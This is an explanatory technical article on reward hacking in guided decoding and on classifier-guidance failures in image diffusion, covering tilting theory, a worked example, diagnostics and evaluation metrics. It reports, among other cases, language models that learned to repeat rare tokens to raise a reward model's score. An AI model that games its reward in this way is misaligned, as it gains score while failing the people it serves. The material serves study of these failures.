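# Reward hacking in guided decoding, compared with guidance failures in image diffusion

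## How generation is steered, and how damage is measured

Guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a generative model while it produces an image or text. A second network, the scorer, rates the partial or finished output, and sampling shifts toward outputs with higher ratings. The generative model, called the base model, keeps its original weights, so different scorers can steer it toward different goals without retraining. For example, a scorer can steer an image model toward pictures of a particular dog breed, or a text model toward politer answers.

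The scorer is the weak point because its rating, called the proxy reward, only approximates the true reward, a quality that no program can compute directly, such as whether a picture looks good or whether an answer helps the person who asked. The two rewards mostly agree on ordinary outputs. Where they disagree, steering harder can raise the proxy reward while the true reward falls, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization.

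Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, steers an image model with the gradient of an image classifier. Attackers use the same kind of gradient to fool classifiers, so guidance could raise the classifier's score without improving the image. Reward models for text are also neural networks that make errors. Whether steering exploits those errors depends on how the reward model's rating is used during generation, and only a measure that the steering did not optimize can show whether it has happened.

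### Images from noise, text from tokens

During a diffusion model's training, a fixed procedure gradually adds random noise to real images until only noise remains. *Image Generation Models* (2026) compares this to a sugar cube dissolving in a cup of tea. A network then learns to reverse the process. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022), each training example is a mixture z = αx + σε of a clean image x and random noise ε, where α and σ set the proportions. The network receives z and learns to predict ε by minimizing the squared error.

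Generation then runs in steps:

1. Draw an array of pure noise.
2. Let the network estimate the noise in the array, and subtract the estimate to get a rough guess at the finished image.
3. Draw a new, slightly less noisy array from a Gaussian distribution whose mean lies between the current array and the guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often a few dozen times, and output the last guess.

Early steps fix the overall layout and late steps the fine detail, as Lai, Song and colleagues explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), and a steering term can enter at every one of them. The entry point is the noise estimate. Divided by −σ, it approximates the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image, which is the direction in which the image becomes more plausible. To steer, one adds a second gradient that points toward higher reward. (Statisticians call the gradient of a log-probability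 its "score". The word has nothing to do with a scorer's ratings.)

A language model builds its output from left to right. The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. From the prompt and the text so far (the prefix), the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler draws one token, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again, until it draws a marker for the end of the text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the probability of a whole sequence as the product of these steps:

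p(s) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) · …

Guided decoding offers less room to steer the output than diffusion does. A diffusion model revises the entire image at every step, so later steps can still correct an early guidance error, while a standard language model never revises a token it has generated. Pixel values are also continuous, so a gradient can change them by tiny amounts. Tokens are discrete, so guidance can't make a similarly small change to a token such as "cat".

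### Where the rewards come from

For a task with labels, a classifier can score the output, and the reward is the log-probability it gives the desired label. Open-ended quality has no labels, so researchers collect comparisons between responses instead. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so it is worth checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the longer answer.

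To build a reward model from such pairs, engineers take a pretrained language model, cut off its output layer and attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952, links these numbers to the raters' choices. If y₁ is the response that the rater chose and y₂ the one that the rater rejected, then

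P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

(This σ is the logistic function and has no connection with the noise level above.) Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

When the two responses get equal scores, the model assigns the rater's choice a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the rejected response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. This is logistic regression on score differences, and image preference models learn from pairs or rankings of pictures in much the same way.

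This recipe leads to several kinds of error. The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those scores does not change it. A raw score of 8 therefore has no meaning on its own, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behavior it leads to. The loss also contains no information about why the rater preferred one response. The Ramaphosa answer was correct, but it was also longer and more hedged, and a reward model can fit that pair by rewarding length. Pooling many raters does not solve this problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling produces a single score that reflects how the researchers sampled and combined the comparisons, not a neutral "human preference".

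The reward model makes its stranger errors on text far from its training pairs, where it must extrapolate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) mentions models that learned to repeat rare tokens because the repetition happened to raise the reward model's score. This repetition is an adversarial artifact in text, a pattern that raises the score without adding any of the content the score is supposed to measure. The standard reward model also has to extrapolate on half-written responses, because it trains only on complete responses and computes its score at the end of them.

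### The tilted distribution

Guidance methods for images and for text mostly state the same goal. They aim to sample from the base model's distribution p after reweighting it by the exponential of the reward:

p_λ(x) = p(x) · exp(λ r(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) exp(λ r(x)).

Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The guidance strength λ is zero for the unsteered base model and grows as the steering gets stronger. Other papers write it as β, w or s, or use its inverse. The reward can also come from a classifier. Lu (2026) points out in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* that if the reward is the log-probability of a label given the image, setting λ = 1 turns the formula into Bayes' rule.

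The exponential may look arbitrary, but it is the exact answer to a natural question: how to gain as much reward as possible while staying near the base model. The usual measure of nearness is the KL divergence of the steered distribution q from p,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x) / p(x)),

which comes out in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when q and p are identical, grows when q favors outputs that are rare under p, and becomes infinite if q contains an output that p never produces. The tilted distribution maximizes expected reward minus KL/λ. Lu gives a proof that takes a few lines. For any distribution q, write out its divergence from the tilted distribution and insert the formula for p_λ:

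KL(q‖p_λ) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) Z / (p(x) exp(λ r(x))) ) = KL(q‖p) − λ E_q[r] + log Z.

Rearranging gives

E_q[r] − KL(q‖p)/λ = (log Z − KL(q‖p_λ)) / λ.

The left side is the quantity to maximize. On the right, q appears only in KL(q‖p_λ), which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p_λ. So p_λ is the unique best choice.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a language model on a reward model, usually maximizes this same expression, and Lambert derives the same optimum. Training changes the model's weights to approach p_λ, whereas guidance tries to sample from p_λ without changing the weights. A mistake in r distorts p_λ, which is the target of both methods.

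The KL term protects less against such scoring errors than one might expect, because its penalty grows only with the logarithm of an output's rarity. Moving all the probability onto a single output incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats for a one-in-a-thousand output and 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million output. A large enough scoring error easily outweighs this penalty.

### A worked example

Suppose a base model has three outputs. A, an adequate answer, has probability 0.90; B, a better answer, has probability 0.099; and C, broken text, has probability 0.001. The scorer ranks A and B correctly, with proxy rewards of 0 and 2, but gives C a reward of 8. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

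At λ = 1, tilting multiplies the three probabilities by e⁰ = 1, e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁸ ≈ 2,981. The products are 0.900, 0.732 and 2.981, which sum to Z = 4.612. Dividing each product by Z gives the last row of the table.

| λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.549 | 0 |
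| 0.5 | 0.735 | 0.220 | 0.045 | 0.80 | 0.588 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.195 | 0.159 | 0.646 | 5.49 | 0.256 | 3.96 |

Mild steering helps. At λ = 0.5, the better answer B has more than doubled its share of the probability and the true reward has risen from 0.549 to 0.588, although C is already gaining. The true reward peaks at a λ slightly below 0.5. C, the broken text, becomes the most probable output at about λ = 0.85 and holds roughly 65% of the probability at λ = 1. The proxy rises throughout, so anyone who watched only the proxy would conclude that λ = 1 was by far the best of the three settings.

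The failure is due entirely to the scorer giving C an 8. If it had given C a 0, the expected true reward at λ = 1 would have been 0.724. An error on an output that turns up once in a thousand samples hardly affects a reward model's measured accuracy.

### Three routes to an unreachable target

With three outputs, exact sampling is easy, even without computing Z. We can draw from the base model, keep the draw with probability exp(λ(r − 8)), and draw again if it is rejected. At λ = 1, this takes about 646 draws per output kept. The method fails for real models because the number of draws grows exponentially with the gap between the highest reward and typical ones, and because it requires knowing the highest reward in advance.

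Generating step by step is also difficult, because to draw one token from the tilted distribution, a sampler would have to multiply each candidate token's base probability by the average of exp(λ r) over all possible continuations. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, note that the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 20 tokens left, there are about 10⁹⁴ of them.

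Exact guidance in diffusion requires the same average in another form. It adds the gradient of log h(z) to each step, where h(z) is the mean of exp(λ r(x)) over all the clean images x that the noisy image z could still become. The literature often calls this forecast of the final reward a soft value function, as in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025). Lu shows that h is also the solution of a differential equation, but that solving the equation is no easier than computing the average. An efficient algorithm for the general case is unlikely. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, cite proofs that exact tilting of diffusion models is NP-hard even for certain quadratic rewards, so an efficient general method would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

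Practical methods therefore approximate, and they take one of three routes.

Gradient methods compute how small changes to the current noisy image would change the scorer's output, and push each denoising step in the direction that raises the score. Classifier guidance, for example, replaces the noise estimate ε with ε − wσ∇log p(c | z), where z is the noisy image, c the wanted label, σ the noise level and w the guidance strength. The scorer has to be differentiable and give sensible ratings for either noisy images or rough estimates of the finished image.

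Token reweighting appends each candidate token to the prefix, rates the result with the scorer, and multiplies the token's base probability by the exponential of λ times that rating. It uses no gradients, but it depends on ratings of unfinished text.

Selection does not change the generating process. Best-of-n draws n finished outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Khalaf and colleagues also study a softer variant, which picks one of the n at random with probabilities proportional to exp(λ r). The base model produces every output unaided, and the KL divergence grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Some methods fall between the routes. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes samplers that work on several unfinished images at once, estimate the eventual reward of each, and use the estimates to decide which to keep.

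The routes differ in how much they expose the scorer's errors. A gradient method can move toward an output like C if the scorer's slope leads there. Best-of-n finds C only if it happens to sample it, which occurs in about 1% of runs with n = 10.

### Telling the causes of damage apart

A bad sample can result from a wrong reward, excessive guidance strength or a poor approximation, and the sample alone is not enough to tell which. To separate these causes, an experimenter raises the guidance strength and tracks how the expected proxy reward and a held-out measure change. A held-out measure is any judge, metric or human rating that the steering did not optimize.

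| Proxy reward | Held-out measure | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking |
| Falls | Falls | Over-steering |
| Rises or falls | Falls, although the reward is correct | Sampler bias |

Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking during generation in nearly these terms. It occurs when increasing the strength past some point lowers the true reward while the proxy and the KL divergence keep rising. They call that point the hacking threshold, and in the three-output example it lies just below λ = 0.5.

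Over-steering needs its own row because exact tilting cannot produce it. The derivative of the expected proxy reward with respect to λ equals the variance of the proxy reward under p_λ, which cannot be negative. So if the expected proxy reward falls as λ increases, the sampler is no longer sampling from p_λ, however bad the reward model is. This typically happens when steps are so large that an image saturates or a text breaks into fragments, which even the reward model scores poorly.

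The same argument applies to sampler bias. If the proxy is the true reward, exact tilting cannot lower the reward, so any decline must come from the approximation. Lost variety is harder to judge because exact tilting also reduces variety. Only the loss beyond what exact tilting would cause counts as sampler bias.

Sampler bias can also raise the proxy reward while the held-out measure falls. Dandapanthula and Boffi analyze a simple, correct quadratic reward on a distribution for which the exact tilt has a formula. A common approximation still overshoots the target and loses most of the variety. They call the result reward hacking, and much of the literature uses the term as broadly. But a better reward model would not repair this damage, so it makes sense to use separate names for the two problems. Diagnosing reward hacking in the narrow sense requires a control, either the same sampler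 with a reward known to be correct or a problem small enough to compute the exact answer.

### What the measures capture and miss

The test is only as good as the held-out measure. For images the most common one is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes tens of thousands of generated images and a reference set of real ones through Inception, a network that learned to classify photographs, and records the network's internal features. It then compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the two sets of features, with subscripts r for real and g for generated:

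FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½).

A lower FID is better, but FID compares only the mean and covariance of image features, so it misses any other difference. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from noise and optimized 512 small images solely to match the feature mean and covariance of ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs. The results still looked like noise, yet their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs. Both figures are high because each sample has only 512 images. FID also rises both when outputs are too scattered and when they are too alike. Guidance moves a model from the first condition toward the second, and a high FID doesn't show which of the two is present.

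*Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that the features themselves miss texture and sharpness, which people notice at once, because a network that learns to recognize objects learns to ignore them. *TRIG* (2026) reviews evidence that resizing or compressing the images shifts the scores. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) discusses how FID can mislead for collections unlike ImageNet, such as human faces, because it responds to how closely the generated images match ImageNet's mix of classes. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Inception-based metrics consistently ranked diffusion models below an older family of generators, although human judges found the diffusion images more realistic.

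The Inception score uses the same network's class predictions. It is high when the network classifies each image with confidence and the images together cover many classes. The calculation doesn't use real images, so a model that repeated one perfect picture per class would score very well. Classifier guidance favors images that are easy to classify, and Ho and Salimans observe that the Inception score rewards this by design. They also raise the possibility that classifier guidance improves FID and the Inception score merely by fooling a related network, since both metrics rely on a classifier.

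Once a metric has been optimized directly, it is no longer useful as independent evidence. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, trained an image generator on FID itself and reached 0.72. Real validation photographs score 1.68 against the same reference set. Lower is better, so by FID the generated images are more realistic than real photographs, yet people can still easily tell the two apart. The training did improve the images, so FID was still a serviceable proxy in that experiment.

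*Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) defines precision as how often generated images land near real ones in feature space, and recall as how much of the real distribution the generated images cover. A model that has narrowed to a few excellent pictures keeps its precision but loses recall. FID combines quality and coverage in one score, while these two metrics measure them separately. Precision and recall still depend on a pretrained network to determine which images are near each other.

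For text, the easiest check is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under some language model. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A steered text with far higher perplexity than ordinary samples is probably incoherent. Low perplexity is weak evidence of quality, because a sentence repeated fifty times is highly predictable, and so are many fluent false statements.

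Another check is the cross-reward score, which is the rating that steered outputs get from a reward model not used in the steering. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a language model against one of the two reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This comparison can reveal errors peculiar to one reward model but not errors that both share. For example, two reward models trained on judgments from similar raters may both overrate long answers.

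In a "gold" reward model setup, researchers treat the scores of one reward model, usually a large one, as the true reward. They use this gold model to label comparisons, train a smaller proxy on those labels, steer generation with the proxy, and measure the results with the gold model. Measuring the true reward at any steering strength then only requires running the gold model, so researchers can draw full curves like the one in the three-output example. However, these curves show how far the proxy departs from the gold model and don't measure how far the gold model departs from people's judgments.

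A language model can also judge which of two responses is better. LLM judges are fast and agree with people often enough to be useful, but they tend to favor longer answers, the answer shown first, and text in their own style. A reward model may well be biased toward longer answers too, in which case the judge will favor outputs that exploit that bias.

Human raters come closest to measuring the true reward, but they cost the most. They disagree with each other, and a confident wrong answer can persuade them, just as it persuaded the raters whose judgments trained the reward model. Lambert adds that labelers in a controlled setting are a stand-in for the people who will use the system. Raters who look at one image at a time also cannot notice that a model keeps producing the same dog in the same pose, so image studies need a measure of coverage as well as human ratings.

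## Classifier gradients and adversarial artifacts in images

The suspicion that guidance produces adversarial artifacts began with classifier guidance, whose basic idea dates from 2015. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) made the method work on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured its effects at different strengths.

### How a guided step works

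For most of the sampling process, the image is too noisy for an ordinary classifier, so Dhariwal and Nichol trained one on noisy images. They added noise to labeled photographs at the levels the diffusion model uses, then trained the classifier to predict the label from the noisy image and the noise level. At 256×256 pixels, the classifier took 46 GPU-days to train, compared with 916 for the diffusion model.

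Each guided step has three parts:

1. The diffusion model takes the current image and computes the mean μ and variance Σ of a Gaussian from which to draw the next, slightly cleaner image.
2. The classifier computes the log-probability of the wanted class y, and backpropagation gives its gradient g, with one number for every pixel value.
3. The sampler moves the mean from μ to μ + sΣg, where s is the guidance strength, and draws the next image from the shifted Gaussian.

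The shift follows from Bayes' rule. The next image x should have a probability proportional to the model's Gaussian multiplied by p(y | x). Over one short step, log p(y | x) is nearly a straight line with slope g, so the logarithm of the product is, up to a constant,

−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + (x − μ)ᵀ g.

Completing the square turns this back into a Gaussian with the same variance and mean μ + Σg. Suppose one pixel has a model mean of 0.50, a variance of 0.01 and a gradient of 3. At a guidance scale of s = 1, the mean moves to 0.53, well within the standard deviation of 0.1. At s = 10, it moves to 0.80, three standard deviations from the model's mean.

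Bayes' rule justifies only a guidance scale of s = 1. For larger values, Dhariwal and Nichol point out that s times the gradient of log p(y | x) is the gradient of log p(y | x)ˢ, so strong guidance acts like a classifier with sharper probabilities. An image with a class probability of 0.9 gets 1.5 times the weight of one with 0.6 at s = 1, and about 58 times the weight at s = 10.

### What weak and strong guidance did

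In their first experiments, Dhariwal and Nichol guided a diffusion model trained without class labels. At guidance strength s = 1, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but they did not look like it. At higher strengths, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images matched the class. For the class "Pembroke Welsh corgi", the images were recognizable as corgis at s = 10 but not at s = 1.

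They then measured both this unconditional model and a conditional one, which receives the class label as an input, on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels:

| Base model | s | FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | none | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
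| Conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The unconditional model at s = 1 comes closest to an adversarial artifact. An unguided sample has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of belonging to any given class, so a classifier probability of 50% is a very large rise in the proxy reward, yet the images did not show the intended class. But two details do not fit reward hacking. The mismatch went away as guidance got stronger, whereas reward hacking gets worse. The Inception score also fell, from 39.70 to 32.92, so the changes that raised the guiding classifier's probability did not have the same effect on the Inception network. An exact classifier and an exact sampler would have produced images of the right class at s = 1, so at least one of them was inexact, but it is not possible to tell which from these measurements.

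Strong guidance also reduces variety. When s rises from 1 to 10 on the conditional model, precision and the Inception score go up, recall falls from 0.52 to 0.32, and FID nearly doubles. Even exact tilting with a correct classifier reduces variety, so some of this loss is inherent to the method, and a worse FID alone does not establish reward hacking. Dhariwal and Nichol concluded that they could raise the strength by a factor of ten "without obtaining adversarial examples". Their evidence is that the images looked right and precision went up, which rules out gross artifacts such as visible noise, but not patterns too faint to see that raise a network's score.

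### The adversarial objection

An adversarial attack starts from a photograph that a classifier labels correctly. The attacker computes the gradient of a wrong class's log-probability with respect to the pixels, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. A few steps are usually enough to change the label, and a person often cannot see any difference from the original. Classifier guidance follows the same kind of gradient, for the class the user wants, over hundreds of steps.

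This similarity led Ho and Salimans to suspect in 2022 that guidance might improve FID and the Inception score merely by fooling the Inception network. Adversarial patterns made for one classifier often work on another, and both the guiding classifier and Inception were trained on ImageNet photographs. They also noted that guidance resembles generative adversarial networks (GANs), older image generators that are trained using a classifier's gradients and were already known to do well on these metrics.

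"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" removes the classifier and steers with the diffusion model's own predictions. This method gave a trade-off between FID and the Inception score similar to that of classifier guidance, so good scores do not require an adversarial attack on a classifier. Classifier guidance may still get part of its improvement from such an attack.

There are reasons to expect guidance to be less adversarial than an attack. An attacker changes a finished image, and nothing removes those changes. In guided sampling, the diffusion model denoises the image after every guidance step, and most samplers add fresh noise, which tends to wash out faint patterns. The classifier has also been trained on noisy images. These protections are limited, because guided diffusion can also generate adversarial images on purpose. *NatADiff* (2025) describes using a classifier's gradients to steer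 a diffusion model toward images that classifiers will mislabel. The attack succeeded more often as guidance strength increased, and the gradients faded smoothly to zero as samples entered the region that the classifier assigns to the target class. Very strong guidance made the samples less realistic and lowered the Inception score in one of the tests. *NatADiff* concludes that adversarial and ordinary guidance work by the same mechanism. The classifier determines whether a gradient adds content to the image or only raises the classifier's score.

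### Why an accurate classifier can have bad gradients

Classifier training minimizes cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct label on the training images. Guidance uses only the rate at which the classifier's probabilities change as the pixels change, and the loss does not depend on that rate.

A proof that circulates in this literature makes the point too strongly. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, repeat an argument from 2020 about a classifier's raw outputs h₁, h₂, …, one for each class. Adding the same arbitrary function k(x) to every output changes the gradient of each output arbitrarily, while the loss and the accuracy stay exactly the same. That is true of the raw outputs. But guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability,

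log p(y | x) = h_y(x) − log Σⱼ exp(hⱼ(x)),

and here k(x) appears once in each term and cancels. The manipulation leaves guidance untouched.

*Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) shows that a classifier used for guidance can have nearly correct probabilities but inaccurate gradients. The paper multiplies the correct class probability by 1 + δ sin(n x₁), a small, fast ripple around 1, where x₁ is one input coordinate. This changes the probability by at most a fraction δ, but it adds roughly nδ cos(n x₁) to the gradient of the log-probability. If δ = 1/n, the probability error shrinks as n grows, while the gradient error stays the same size.

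They checked this on a two-class problem with 50 input dimensions, whose exact answer is known. As n went from 10 to 1,000, the classifier's KL divergence from the true label probabilities fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, which is almost perfect. The mean squared error of its gradient stayed at 0.343. The true gradient at x₁ = 0 is 0.6, or 0.36 when squared, so the error was about as large as the gradient itself. With δ = 1/√n, the KL divergence still fell, from about 0.02 to 0.002, while the gradient error grew from 4 to 300.

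No one would train such a classifier deliberately, but the example shows that low loss does not guarantee accurate gradients. Sahu and colleagues also prove that if the classifier is as smooth as the true label probabilities, a KL divergence of ε² limits the squared gradient error to about dε/σ², ignoring logarithms and constants, where d is the number of input dimensions and σ is the noise level. They show that the dependence on ε cannot be improved. The guarantee is limited because reducing this bound by a factor of 10 requires reducing the KL divergence by a factor of 100, and d is 49,152 for a 128×128 color image. Typical deep classifiers also may not satisfy all of the conditions, according to Sahu and colleagues. They recommend choosing guidance classifiers for smoothness as well as accuracy.

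### Replacing the classifier with a robust one

Kawar and colleagues had already tried something similar, keeping Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier architecture but changing how it was trained. They altered each noisy training image to fool the classifier they were training, using up to seven gradient steps and changing the image by no more than 0.5 in total Euclidean distance. They stopped the attack as soon as the classifier made a mistake, then trained it to give the altered image its correct label. Stopping early mattered because heavy noise combined with a full attack would have overwhelmed the classifier at the start of training.

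This kind of adversarial training makes the loss depend on the classifier's gradients, because the gradients determine the attacked images. Other researchers had reported in 2019 that it also has a useful side effect, which is that the classifier's gradients tend to look like the object being classified. Kawar and colleagues saw the same on noisy images. Their robust classifier's gradients showed recognizable features of the object, while those of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier contained much more of what looked like noise. When they changed photographs to maximize the probability of another class, the robust classifier produced visible features of that class, while Dhariwal and Nichol's mostly produced adversarial noise. So a classifier trained on noisy images still has partly adversarial gradients, at least on clean photographs.

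The question is how much this matters once the diffusion model is involved. Kawar and colleagues guided the same conditional model with each classifier, on ImageNet at 128×128 pixels, using the strength that gave each classifier its best result:

| Guidance | s | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary noise-trained classifier | 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
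| Adversarially robust classifier | 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Ordinary guidance lowered FID by 2.94, and the robust classifier lowered it by another 0.12. If ordinary guidance had improved FID mostly by fooling Inception, a classifier with far less adversarial gradients should have lost much of that improvement, but it lost none. If adversarial gradients had seriously damaged the images, removing most of them should have improved FID by much more than 0.12. Part of the difference between the last two rows comes from the strength setting. At s = 0.5, both classifiers had a precision of 0.77, and recall was 0.59 for the ordinary classifier and 0.60 for the robust one. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images, FID was 7.67 without guidance, and the best FID was 7.62 with the ordinary classifier and 7.58 with the robust one.

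The difference between the two classifiers was larger in human ratings than in FID. Kawar and colleagues generated 200 pairs of images, using the same class and random seed within each pair but different guiding classifiers, and asked which image was more realistic and closer to its label. About 25 people rated each pair. Of the 5,018 answers, 40.4% favored the robust classifier, 32.4% favored the ordinary one, and the rest expressed no preference. The robust classifier won 61.5% of the pairs and lost 31.5%. When a win required agreement from 80% of those who chose a side, it won 21.5% and lost 8.5%, and the remaining 70% had no clear winner. The ordinary classifier's winning images mostly had better lighting, saturation or focus.

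The survey suggests that ordinary guidance harms images in some ways that FID does not detect, although the raters did not agree strongly on most pairs. But the two classifiers ran at different guidance strengths, and the robust one's setting favors precision over variety. Raters who judge single images cannot notice lost variety, so the setting probably accounts for some of their preference for the robust classifier's images.

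Adversarial gradients seem to have been a minor problem in classifier guidance as Dhariwal and Nichol designed it, with a classifier trained on noisy images. They are a more serious problem with classifiers that were not trained this way.

### Classifiers trained on clean images

Training a new noisy-image classifier for every diffusion model and goal is inconvenient when many ordinary networks are free to download. From 2022 on, researchers looked for ways to use these networks without retraining them, and the resulting methods are called training-free guidance.

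A classifier trained on clean images does not work when applied directly to noisy ones. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier to distinguish four kinds of sports ball on a white background. Its accuracy was 99.2% on clean images but 26.65% on the diffusion model's noisy images, where guessing would give 25%. A classifier with the same architecture, trained on noisy images, reached 64.1% on them, although many show no visible structure.

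Training-free methods therefore score the estimate of the finished image that the diffusion model already makes at every step. If ε̂ is the noise it predicts in the current image z, the estimate is

x̂ = (z − σε̂) / α.

The classifier rates x̂, and backpropagation carries the gradient through the classifier and then through the diffusion model to z. This takes far more memory than ordinary guidance. The estimate x̂ is also blurry at first, because it averages all the images that z could still become, so the classifier rates an image unlike any in its training set.

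A low loss on x̂ does not guarantee a good picture. In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean photographs, to steer an ImageNet diffusion model toward a blue songbird. They compared the classifier's loss at each step with its loss on 100 real photographs of the bird. In a successful run, the loss oscillated at first and then dropped quickly. In a failed run, the loss also became low, but the picture was wrong. The failed picture is an adversarial artifact in the strict sense, and a much clearer case than anything in Dhariwal and Nichol's results.

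To see what the classifier gradients contained, Shen and colleagues left out the diffusion model and took 1,000 gradient steps on a random background. With a classifier trained on noisy images, the result resembled the target, a rooster or a goldfinch, but with ResNet-50 it showed nothing recognizable.

### Why noise smooths a classifier

Shen and colleagues explain the difference through Lipschitz constants. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L·r. A classifier that a tiny perturbation can fool has a very large L, or no finite one. They prove that averaging over noise always gives a finite L. Let ℓ be any loss with absolute value at most C, however jagged, and average it over Gaussian noise of size σ:

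ℓ̄(x) = E[ℓ(x + σε)], with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian.

Then ℓ̄ is Lipschitz with constant C√(2/(πσ²)).

A short calculation shows where this comes from. The averaged loss is an integral of ℓ against a Gaussian centered on x. Moving x moves only the Gaussian, so we can differentiate the Gaussian and leave ℓ alone. In any direction v of length one, the slope of ℓ̄ is

E[ℓ(x + σε)(ε·v)] / σ.

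Since |ℓ| ≤ C, the absolute value of the slope is at most C·E|ε·v|/σ. The product ε·v is a standard Gaussian variable with mean absolute value √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so the bound is about 0.80·C/σ, which is the stated constant.

For C = 10, the slope cannot exceed 8 at σ = 1, but at σ = 0.01 the limit is about 800. The limit therefore gives strong protection early in sampling, when the image is mostly noise, and almost none in the last steps. This agrees with what Kawar and colleagues saw when they applied a noise-trained classifier to clean photographs. Sahu and colleagues' ripple behaves the same way. Averaging sin(n x₁) over noise of size σ multiplies it by exp(−n²σ²/2). For n = 10, this factor is about 0.000004 at σ = 0.5, so the ripple disappears, but it is 0.88 at σ = 0.05, so most of the ripple remains.

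The proposition is a simplified model of a real noise-trained classifier, which learns to label noisy images and does not literally average a clean classifier's loss. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit unless one is imposed, and limiting the gradient's size does not ensure that it points in the right direction. Still, the explanation predicts which classifiers cause trouble, and the gradient pictures support this prediction.

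### Random augmentation

Shen and colleagues average the classifier's gradients over several randomly altered copies of x̂ at each sampling step, and the sampler follows the average. The alterations are ones commonly used to enlarge training sets, such as shifting the picture, resizing it, changing its colors or cutting out a patch. A shift of a few pixels disrupts a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions but leaves a bird recognizable. They argue that averaging over added noise instead would be impractical, because images have so many dimensions that a usable average would need too many noisy copies. With ten transformations, the gradients of ResNet-50 alone began to show the color and shape of the target.

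They also made the step size adaptive and built both changes into FreeDoM, an existing training-free method. Fifty sampling steps had been too few for FreeDoM to turn a face to the left when the base model tended to generate faces looking right, and the adaptive step size addresses this separate problem.

On a model of celebrity faces, the combination followed the instructions more closely than FreeDoM. FID fell from 38.65 to 33.31 with a map of facial regions as the instruction, from 52.18 to 41.26 with a sketch, and from 46.13 to 41.25 with text. On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues steered the sampler with one version of CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a caption. To avoid rewarding adversarial images, they evaluated the results with a different, larger version. The larger version's score rose from 25.9 to 27.7.

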